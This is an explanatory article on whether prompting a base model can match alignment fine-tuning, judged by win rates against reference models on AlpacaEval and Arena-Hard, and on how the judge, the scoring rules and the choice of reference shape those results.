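# Alignment by Prompting and Alignment by Fine-Tuning: What Win Rates Against Chat Models Show

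## What is being compared, and why is a win rate used?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It can write at any length by picking one token, adding it to the passage and repeating. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Most assistants that people talk to are chat models, which are base models that a developer has trained further to answer users.

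A cheaper way to get an assistant is to leave the base model unchanged and word the prompt so that a helpful answer becomes the most likely continuation. Since at least 2022, researchers have been measuring how close prompting comes to further training, often using a win rate, which is roughly how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's.

### What a base model does with a question

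Pretraining does not teach a model that a question calls for an answer. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. A chat model would reply that the capital is Paris.

Han (2023) points out in *In-Context Alignment* that a base model makes a reasonable prediction when it follows a question with more questions, because a question on a web page may appear in a list of related questions with no reply beneath it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model may also repeat the question, add background to it, or give an answer that is incoherent or not very helpful.

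A base model's poor answer often still contains the right fact. Lambert prints an output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Given the same opening, the chat model Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

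Newer base models vary in how strongly they show this behaviour. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no instructions. They used another language model to classify each response as an attempted answer or a mere continuation of the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models attempted answers more often when a short template framed the question as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

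Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text already contained questions joined to their answers. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. A newer base model may therefore already have had some of an assistant's training. If a prompt turns it into a good assistant, that earlier training may be part of the reason.

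### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Alignment fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it follows instructions and behaves as its developers intend. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a collection of instructions, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers token by token. SFT has the same objective as pretraining and differs only in its data and in not training the model to predict the user's messages.

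Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

- Labellers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 training prompts.
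- Labellers ranked several model answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a separate reward model on these rankings to predict which answer a labeller would prefer.
- The team then had the fine-tuned model answer about 31,000 further prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

SFT trains the model to imitate a particular answer. RLHF evaluates whole answers and, as Lambert stresses, also teaches the model what to avoid. Developers have since added more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A 2026 chat model has typically had far more training after pretraining than InstructGPT had.

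Prompt-only alignment does not change the model's weights. One method is to put in-context examples, which are sample questions with good answers, before the user's question. The base model continues the pattern and writes the same kind of answer. In Han's prompts, each example consisted of a question, a phrase announcing an example answer, and the answer itself. The user's question came last in the same format, with the answer left for the model to write.

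A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. It might give the date, describe the assistant's manner or, in Lambert's example, tell the model to talk like a pirate. During fine-tuning, a chat model learns a format with separate places for system instructions, user messages and its own replies, so it has practice treating the system prompt as instructions. A base model processes the system prompt as ordinary text. The prompt can still help, because opening with a description of a careful, helpful assistant makes a careful, helpful reply more likely. Lin and colleagues placed a system prompt and as few as three fixed examples before every question.

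### Two comparisons under one name

"Prompting versus fine-tuning" can refer to either of two experiments, and people often cite results from one as if they came from the other.

Some researchers take a base model, align it with a prompt alone, and compare it with its chat version or another chat model of similar size. Han did this with the base version of Llama 2, and Lin and colleagues did it with base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Their experiments test whether a base model needs any alignment fine-tuning to serve as an assistant.

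Other researchers start with a chat model, give one copy a system prompt and train another copy further. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used both methods to try to give the chat versions of three small models each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a loving one. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tried to make advice reflect a user's own values, either by naming the relevant values in the prompt or by training a small set of additional weights for each value. The practical question is whether someone who already has a competent assistant must train it again to change its character or priorities.

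Successfully prompting a chat model cannot show that alignment fine-tuning is unnecessary, because the model follows system prompts partly as a result of that fine-tuning. A prompt that fails on a chat model would not necessarily fail the same way on a base model either. When a chat model slips out of a sarcastic persona, it returns to the default manner its developers trained into it, and a base model has no such default.

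Most direct comparisons of prompted base models with chat models used models from 2022 to 2024 and judged general helpfulness. The chat-model studies by Maiya and colleagues and by Poole and Jahanbakhsh are newer and have narrower targets, and they do not always report win rates. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the correlation between the order of values expressed in a response and the order in the user's profile. The "base model" in their results is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, without any personalisation.

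### Why researchers ask which answer is better

A researcher can grade arithmetic or a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but much of what people ask of an assistant has no key. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort a set of prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Requests to write something new made up 45.6% of them, and open questions, brainstorming and chat made up another 32%. About 8% were classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, for which a key is comparatively easy to write. Their illustrative prompts include requests for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career and for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Many different replies to either could be good.

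The lack of an answer key affected training as well as testing. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, OpenAI said it trained on human preferences because the problems were "complex and subjective" and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

Many researchers instead ask judges to grade each answer separately, say from 1 to 5. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both grades and preferences between pairs of answers for a set of open-ended questions. Grades are hard to compare because one judge's 4 may be another's 3, and a judge's own standard can drift over a long session. Choosing between two answers to the same question requires no agreed scale. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that absolute scores are hard to define reliably for tasks such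 as role-playing, and uses comparisons instead. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) also favours relative judgements, to reduce noise in the ratings.

Comparison discards information, though. A narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one, and an answer can win even when both are poor.

Researchers usually combine many such choices into a single figure by having every tested model answer the same prompts as one fixed model, called the reference model. The win rate is the share of those prompts on which the judge, a person or another language model, prefers the tested model's answer to the reference model's. A tie usually counts as half a win.

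### Three claims that a win rate may be used to support

If a prompted base model and a chat model reach the same win rate against the same reference model, a reader might draw conclusions of very different strength: that judges like their answers equally often on these prompts, that the two models have the same abilities, or that they would behave alike under pressure from users or in new situations.

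The data support the claim about preference most directly. It holds for a particular set of prompts, reference model and judge, and changing any of these can change the win rate. Ouyang and colleagues likewise describe their procedure as fitting the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

Equal preference does not imply equal ability, as InstructGPT shows. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what the user had asked, but this does not show that it knew more or reasoned better. As RLHF made the model's answers more popular, its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing pretraining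 text back into the training.

Lambert similarly notes that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can raise a model's results on preference-based tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena, but the improvement does not always carry over to harder skills. Models with equal win rates could likewise differ in skill at mathematics or programming if the test prompts rarely call for either. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches format and style. Someone who accepts it has a reason to expect a base model and its chat version to be about equally able, but the hypothesis needs evidence of its own.

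A win rate is even less able to show whether two models behave similarly under pressure, because it is measured on ordinary requests. Users also argue, carry on long conversations and sometimes try to talk a model out of its instructions. Maiya and colleagues asked a judge which of two in-persona answers was more coherent. On Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, the fine-tuned version beat the system-prompted version only 56.5% of the time, close to an even split. But when they added instructions to drop any role-play and respond naturally, the system-prompted personas often went back to behaving like a generic helpful assistant, while the fine-tuned personas held up best on average across the three models. This shows that a judge comparing ordinary answers can miss a weakness that appears when one sentence is added to the prompt, though it does not establish how a prompted base model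 would fare, since every model in the study was a chat model.

A win rate measures how often a judge preferred one model's answers to another's on a set of prompts. Concluding that the two models have equal abilities, or behave similarly under pressure, requires a further argument. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), broader inferences from a test score depend on more conditions, and evidence against any of those conditions weakens the inference. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that even a well-supported claim about a model's capability does not by itself show that a test result will hold in practice.

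## How is a win rate against a reference model produced?

To compute a win rate, a researcher can take the prompts, the reference model's answers and the judging code from a public benchmark. Two popular benchmarks are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, whose latest versions are AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2.0.

Comparing every model with one reference takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 16,500 comparisons against one reference and 173,250 across all pairs. But with a single reference, the judge never sees two tested models side by side, so any claim about which of them is better depends on the reference.

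### From prompts to verdicts

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from the test sets of five earlier projects. To get harder prompts for Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations of more than one turn, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five. They took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics to make the 500 in the first version. Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts, mostly on coding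 and mathematics, and 250 creative-writing prompts.

The tested model then answers each prompt once. Its answers depend on the decoding settings, which determine how tokens are chosen from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the model takes the most probable token at every step. At higher temperatures, it picks at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so a second run gives different answers. A maximum length can cut an answer off mid-sentence, which will often make it lose. A prompted base model also needs a stopping rule, or it may answer the user and then write another question. A paper should state these settings, because changing them can change the win rate.

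The judge receives the prompt and the two answers, labelled A and B. Most researchers use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, 1,000 human judgments cost $300 and take about ten hours of work. The benchmark's original GPT-4 judge took under 25 minutes and cost $13.60.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) prints Arena-Hard's instructions to the judge in full. The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt, then compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes. It considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative, and looks for missing information. Finally, it picks one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are about the same, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

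A judge may favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Arena-Hard therefore shows the judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, so its 500 prompts yield 1,000 judgments per model. AlpacaEval shows each pair once, in random order. Over its 805 prompts, the effect of a preference for one position should roughly average out, though it can still decide individual verdicts.

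A program then has to find the verdict in the judge's text. Yorke's program takes the last label in double square brackets, since a judge may mention several labels while reasoning. If it finds no label in one of the two orders, the prompt drops out of the comparison. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, 16,996 of 17,000 calls gave a readable verdict. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18 of about 1,000 calls failed. Some hit the length limit, and others produced hundreds of thousands of blank characters.

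AlpacaEval 2 scores each prompt by the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens standing for the two answers, rather than by a written label. If the judge assigns 80% to the tested model's answer, that prompt counts as 0.8 of a win. If the two answers are identical, each model gets half a win.

### The two benchmarks and their status in 2026

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
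| Prompts | 805 general instructions | 500 hard queries and 250 creative-writing queries |
| Default reference model | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version) | o3-mini for hard queries, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo (the same version) | Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 |
| Order of answers | One order, chosen at random | Both orders |
| Verdict | A probability between 0 and 1 | One of five labels |
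| Adjustment of the main score | For length | For style |

Papers that report "Arena-Hard v2.0" results may have used different judges, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which judge each one used. Yorke found that the benchmark's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with a style adjustment as the official configuration, while the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. *RLBFF* (2025) follows the official configuration, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 rates OpenAI's own models too highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4.1 as the default.

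AlpacaEval 2 is now mainly of historical interest. Its official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and has no models from 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software company Klu. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 Turbo version used as both judge and reference. The reference model's saved answers remain usable, but researchers can no longer get new verdicts from that judge through OpenAI's service. The toolkit gained a GPT-4.1 judge in August 2025, but Klu warns that the new judge's results are not comparable with the published ones.

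Researchers still use Arena-Hard v2.0, as Yorke did in October 2026, but its parts are ageing too. Its data last changed in May 2025, according to LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. Google Cloud's *Model versions* page lists retirement dates of 1 June 2026 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the creative-writing reference, and no earlier than 16 October 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### From verdicts to a win rate

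The simplest calculation counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of prompts

Suppose a model wins on 400 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, ties on 100 and loses on 305. For simplicity, assume the judge gives verdicts rather than probabilities. A tie counts as half a win, so the win rate is (400 + 50) ÷ 805 = 0.559, or 55.9%.

Another 805 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference from the spread of the results across prompts:

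1. Score each prompt 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average score is 0.559.
2. Average the squares of the scores: (400 × 1 + 100 × ¼) ÷ 805 = 0.5280.
3. Subtract the square of the average, 0.3125, to get the variance, 0.2155. Its square root, 0.464, is the standard deviation.
4. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of 805, which is 28.4. The standard error is 0.0164, or about 1.6 percentage points.

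A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.2 points, on either side of the win rate, from 52.7% to 59.1%. It excludes 50%, so chance in which prompts were sampled is unlikely to explain the tested model's lead.

Arena-Hard produces two judgments per prompt, which a researcher should average before doing this calculation. The two judgments concern the same answers and tend to agree, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Li and colleagues get their intervals by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw comparisons at random from those collected, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the scores each time. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the interval.

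With five labels, the win rate also depends on how much a strong preference counts, and that choice can change which model comes out ahead. Under Arena-Hard's rules, a model earns three wins when the judge strongly prefers its answer and one win when the preference is slight, while a tie gives each model half a win. If the judge slightly prefers the tested model in 60 of 100 judgments and strongly prefers the reference in the other 40, the simple formula gives a win rate of 60%. Under Arena-Hard's weights, the tested model has 60 wins and the reference 120, which gives 33%. Yorke's main analysis instead spaces the five labels evenly from 0 to 100, which would give 45.

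### Predicting a match that nobody judged

A win rate relates one tested model to the reference. To compare two tested models, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every system a single number for its strength, and the chance that one system beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

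A's odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Under this formula, the odds equal e raised to the power a − b, so the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds. The model in the example has odds of 0.559 ÷ 0.441 = 1.268 against the reference, which makes its strength 0.237 higher.

Elo scores, familiar from chess, express the same gap on another scale:

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

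Odds of 1.268 give a gap of 400 × 0.103, or about 41 points. Converting the ends of the 95% interval the same way gives a range of about 19 to 64 points.

Now suppose a second model wins 40% of its comparisons with the same reference, so its odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.667. The first model's predicted odds against the second are 1.268 ÷ 0.667 = 1.90. Its predicted win rate is 1.90 ÷ 2.90, or about 66%, although no judge has compared the two.

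When every comparison involves the same reference, this conversion leaves the ranking by win rate unchanged, because a higher win rate always means a higher strength. It adds a predicted margin, which depends on the assumption that all the systems lie on a single scale of strength. This assumption rules out, for example, a model that does unusually well against one opponent.

The Bradley-Terry model can badly mispredict a direct comparison even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose A's answer is better than B's on every prompt, and the reference's answer is worse than both on half the prompts and better than both on the other half. A and B each have a win rate of 50% against the reference, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even match, but A would win every direct comparison. A prompted model and a fine-tuned one with equal win rates against a reference therefore might not tie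 if a judge compared them directly.

Judges are not perfectly consistent either. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for contradictory preferences on AlpacaEval's prompts, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found contradictions on 8.45% of prompts for three closely matched models and on 3.98% for three clearly separated ones. These mostly averaged out, and the overall win rates of 20 models contained no such cycle after both answer orders were combined. However, the margins were less consistent, and some rankings changed with the reference model. The single scale therefore orders models that are far apart fairly well, but it is less reliable for estimating how much one of two similar models would win by.

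### Scores for single answers

Some benchmarks have no reference model. In MT-Bench (2023), a judge rates each answer on its own from 1 to 10. The benchmark has 80 tasks, ten in each of eight areas such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Each task has a first prompt and a follow-up, so the judge rates 160 answers, and the model's score is the average rating. For some tasks, including those on mathematics and code, the judge also receives a correct solution, called a reference answer, to check the model's work against.

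An average rating cannot be converted into a win rate. Suppose one model scores 8 on every prompt, while another scores 9 on 80% of prompts and 2 on the rest. The second model wins on 80% of prompts, but its average is only 7.6.

Ratings tend to be worse than pairwise comparisons at separating good models. Li and colleagues tested this with 20 leading models of early 2024, counting the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench, which uses ratings, separated 22.6% of the pairs, while the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2% and Arena-Hard separated 87.4%. The scoring method is only one possible reason for the gap, since MT-Bench also has far fewer prompts and Li and colleagues selected Arena-Hard's prompts for difficulty.

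Several of the best-known studies of prompting report ratings, but people sometimes cite them as if they had reported win rates. Lin and colleagues' main results for prompted base models, for example, are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. A base model whose average is close to a chat model's might still narrowly lose most direct comparisons. Readers also can't tell from a benchmark's name which kind of number a paper reports. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0 but has the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language quality.

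### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 53% to 59% in the example shows how much the win rate would vary if a researcher drew more prompts of the same kind and changed nothing else. It also partly reflects chance variation in single answers and verdicts, which adds to the spread across prompts. A change that shifts the results on many prompts in the same direction can move the win rate far outside the interval.

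Using a different kind of prompt is one such change. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the chat version of Llama 2 70B, GPT-4's advantage grew with the number of qualities the prompts had. A benchmark of easy prompts would have shown a smaller gap between the two models, and its interval would not have reflected the effect of the easier prompts.

The answers also depend on the researcher's choices. Generating one answer per prompt with one group of settings doesn't show how a different temperature or length limit would have changed the answers. In prompt-only alignment, the researcher must also choose the in-context examples, and three different ones might give a different win rate. The usual confidence interval treats the examples as fixed, so it doesn't include this variation.

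The same judge can score the same answers differently from one run to the next. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as the judge three times on the same answers to Arena-Hard's hard queries, with the same instructions and a temperature of zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.2 and 53.5. Between any two runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on about 21% of prompts, but these changes mostly cancelled out. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, the tested model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in a list of 28.

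Errors that favour one side do not cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, adding test prompts narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias. They correct the bias using a smaller set of answers that people have also marked, and widen the interval to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

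The reference model can affect the win rate more than any of these. The first version of AlpacaEval compared models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% with a standard error of 0.7 points. Klu lists GPT-4 at 23.6% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge.

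## How much does the result depend on the reference model?

Changing the reference model can change the apparent gap between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one, and sometimes which of them appears better. Both happened in the experiment Han published in August 2023, where he compared the same models against two references.

### Nine examples in place of fine-tuning

Han worked mainly with the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and chose a new set of in-context examples for each test prompt. The examples came from a pool of 9,716 opening questions in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, had answered each question. A search program found the questions most similar to the test prompt and placed them before it with their answers, the most similar one last. The examples filled about 3,000 tokens, which held 9.4 examples on average.

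The test prompts were the 300 from LIMA, a 2023 project on fine-tuning with little data. They cover creative writing, open-ended questions and brainstorming. Each model answered every prompt five times, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003. The share of outright wins depended heavily on the examples:

| Prompt given to the Llama 2 13B base model | Outright wins against text-davinci-003 |
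|---|---|
| No examples | 11.4% |
| 10.8 examples chosen at random | 62.9% |
| 9.4 examples chosen for similarity | 78.4% |

Random examples produced about three quarters of the improvement, and choosing relevant ones added the rest. Han also tried the older Llama 1 13B base model, which won only 36.7% of the time with retrieved examples. Its prompt had room for an average of just 3.2 examples, so the result doesn't separate the effects of weaker pretraining and fewer examples.

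For comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 13B won 84.1% of the time. Han estimated that Meta trained it on about 28,000 example answers and 2.9 million human preference judgments. Guanaco 13B, which other researchers fine-tuned from Llama 1 on about 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 76.9%. Han concluded that the prompted model was comparable to strong fine-tuned ones.

The prompted model was less predictable when a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, politely refusing in one answer and complying in another. Han suspects that the retrieved examples caused this, since some showed refusals and others showed ordinary answers.

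### The same models against a stronger reference

Han also compared several of the models with ChatGPT as it was in June 2023, a much stronger reference than text-davinci-003. Here Han reported wins and ties together, which treats a tie as a full win. Counted that way, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 53.7%, although it lost 46.3% of its comparisons and won only 19.0%. Counting each tie as half a win gives these win rates:

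| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base, prompted | 80.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 84.4% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 70B base, prompted | 90.9% | 36.4% |

The two columns imply different gaps in strength between the same two models, which would not happen if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly. Against text-davinci-003, the 13B chat model has odds of 5.39 and the prompted 13B model has odds of 4.22, a ratio of 1.28, or 42 Elo points. Against ChatGPT, the odds are 0.80 and 0.37, a ratio of 2.14, or 132 Elo points. With a 42-point gap, the chat model would win 56% of direct comparisons with the prompted model. With a 132-point gap, it would win 68%.

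The order of the other pair reverses. The prompted 70B model is 106 Elo points ahead of the 13B chat model when text-davinci-003 is the reference, and 58 points behind it when ChatGPT is. Counting ties as half does not cause the reversal, which also appears in Han's own figures: the prompted 70B model leads by 88.5% to 84.1% against text-davinci-003 and trails by 53.7% to 58.0% against ChatGPT.

Chance might explain part of the change in the 13B gap. The 17-point difference against ChatGPT is more than five times its standard error of about 3.3 points, if each model gave one answer to each of the 300 prompts, as the published percentages suggest. The 3.5-point difference against text-davinci-003 is less certain, because its standard error is about 1.4 points if the five answers to each prompt count as independent evidence and about 3.0 if they count as one. The two Elo gaps therefore differ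 by two to three standard errors.

The reversal is harder to explain by chance. The 70B model's lead against one reference and its deficit against the other are each about 2.5 standard errors, even if we cautiously count every five answers as one. If the true order were the same under both references, at least one of those differences would have to be due to chance.

The source of the in-context examples may also have mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the example answers, and it is closely related to the ChatGPT model used as the second reference. A base model that imitates ChatGPT's answers may often match them but seldom beat them. The prompted 70B model tied 34.7% of the time and won 19.0%, which fits this explanation. But the 13B chat model also tied 27.3% of the time with no such examples in its prompt, so the ties are weak evidence. Repeating the test with examples from a different source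 would help show whether the source mattered.

### Why the strongest model makes a poor reference

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the effect of the reference on a much larger scale in March 2026. They used each of their 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard v2.0, and also had a judge compare every pair of models directly. They did both with each of five judges (DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3), for a total of 866,250 judgments.

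For each reference, they ranked the models by win rate and compared that ranking with the one from all pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking Google model, with a tau of .957. The worst was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with .818. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so the ranking based on Gemma reversed about 5 pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking, and the ranking based on o3 reversed about 21.

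The model o3 was also the strongest of the 22. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted tau against the strength of the reference and found an inverted U, in which mid-strength models were the best references and the strongest and weakest were the worst. The shape appeared with all five judges, and o3 was the worst reference for each. The same shape appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B each had a tau of .964, while Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, had .600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the family that supplies AlpacaEval 2's default reference, was second worst at .782.

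If the reference model is very strong or very weak, many prompts don't help rank the tested models, because they all lose to it or all beat it. For example, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the reference, those prompts can't show which of the other models are better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts when each is compared with the reference. With o3 as the reference, an average of only 45% of prompts were informative across all pairs of models. The highest average was 61%, with o3-mini as the reference.

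Even with an ideal reference, many prompts don't distinguish between two models. If the judge gives only a win, tie or loss and its preferences are consistent, two models receive different verdicts only when the reference's answer falls between theirs in quality or ties with just one of them. Ignoring ties, a reference that ranks exactly in the middle of the models separates about half of the pairs, and any other reference separates fewer. Arena-Hard's five labels raise the figure above 50% because they also distinguish slight wins from strong ones.

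Han's first reference, text-davinci-003, had the same weakness. The prompted 13B model beat it on 78.4% of comparisons and the chat model beat it on 84.1%, so at least 62.5% of comparisons must have been wins for both models. Those shared wins don't help show which of the two is better. Against ChatGPT, the models could have shared wins on as few as 4% of comparisons. ChatGPT was therefore probably the more informative reference for this pair, although the origin of the in-context examples complicates the result.

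Whether a reference model is of middling strength depends on the models being tested. Arena-Hard's default reference for hard prompts, o3-mini, worked well for the 22 models in the study, with a tau of .948. Much stronger models might beat it on most prompts, in which case a stronger reference would be better. Ouyang and colleagues also used a reference of middling strength among the models they compared when they evaluated InstructGPT in 2022.

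### How the effect compares with changing the judge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared each ranking with the Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on people's votes. When the judges compared all pairs, tau ranged from .33 for the worst judge to .51 for the best, a difference of .18. Switching from the best reference model to the worst reduced tau by .18 to .31, depending on the judge.

They conclude that the reference matters about as much as the judge, and often more. "About as much" is the safer reading because they chose the extremes from 22 references but from only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger group tend to be further apart.

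The judges' low agreement with people also limits what the study shows. Even with no reference model involved, the judges' rankings put between a quarter and a third of model pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking (tau of .33 to .51). Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts, since Arena visitors write their own and Arena-Hard selects difficult ones. Either way, a reference that reproduces the all-pairs ranking reproduces the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, several single references matched the human ranking better than the all-pairs ranking did.

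In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for placing a new model on a human scale using only a language model's verdicts on it. They proved that adding more of these verdicts does not remove the uncertainty in the original human scores.

An earlier study found more support for using a single reference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 models and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. With GPT-4o as the judge and Arena-Hard's prompts, the all-pairs ranking had a tau of .80 with the human ranking, and a ranking that used only an early version of GPT-4 as the reference had a tau of .83. For most strong judges, the single reference did about as well as all pairs.

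But that agreement fell sharply when Gao and colleagues looked only at models of similar strength. In one test with GPT-4o as the judge, tau dropped by 25 points when they kept only pairs whose Arena ratings were within about 40 points of each other. The better model should win about 56% of the time at a 40-point rating gap, and Han's first reference implied a gap of about that size between the prompted 13B model and the chat version. A single reference may be good enough to rank models of widely varying strength but still be unreliable for this comparison.

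### How many prompts a small difference needs

An ordinary benchmark may be too small to detect a modest difference between two models when they are compared through a reference model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a sign test would need. The test counts the informative prompts on which the first model got the better verdict, then gives the probability of a count at least that high if the models were equally good.

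Suppose the first model truly gets the better verdict on a share p of the informative prompts. The number of informative prompts needed is approximately:

n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

Using 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55, the numerator is (0.822 + 0.419)², or 1.54, and the denominator is 0.0025. Dividing them gives just over 616, so the test needs 617 informative prompts.

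The benchmark must be larger than that, because many of its prompts will be uninformative. Dividing 617 by 0.61, the share for the most informative reference, gives 1,012 prompts. Dividing by 0.45, the share for o3, gives 1,372. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as reference | Total with o3 as reference |
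|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, enough to reliably detect a 60% share but not a 55% share. A test that also uses the size of each preference needs fewer prompts, but still 930 with a typical reference.

These figures assume that the researcher decided in advance which model should be better. A test that allows for a difference in either direction needs about 783 informative prompts to detect a 55% share, which means nearly 1,300 prompts in total with o3-mini.

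The prompted and fine-tuned versions of one base model could easily be this close. A study that finds no significant difference between them on a few hundred prompts may have used too few prompts to detect a difference in quality.

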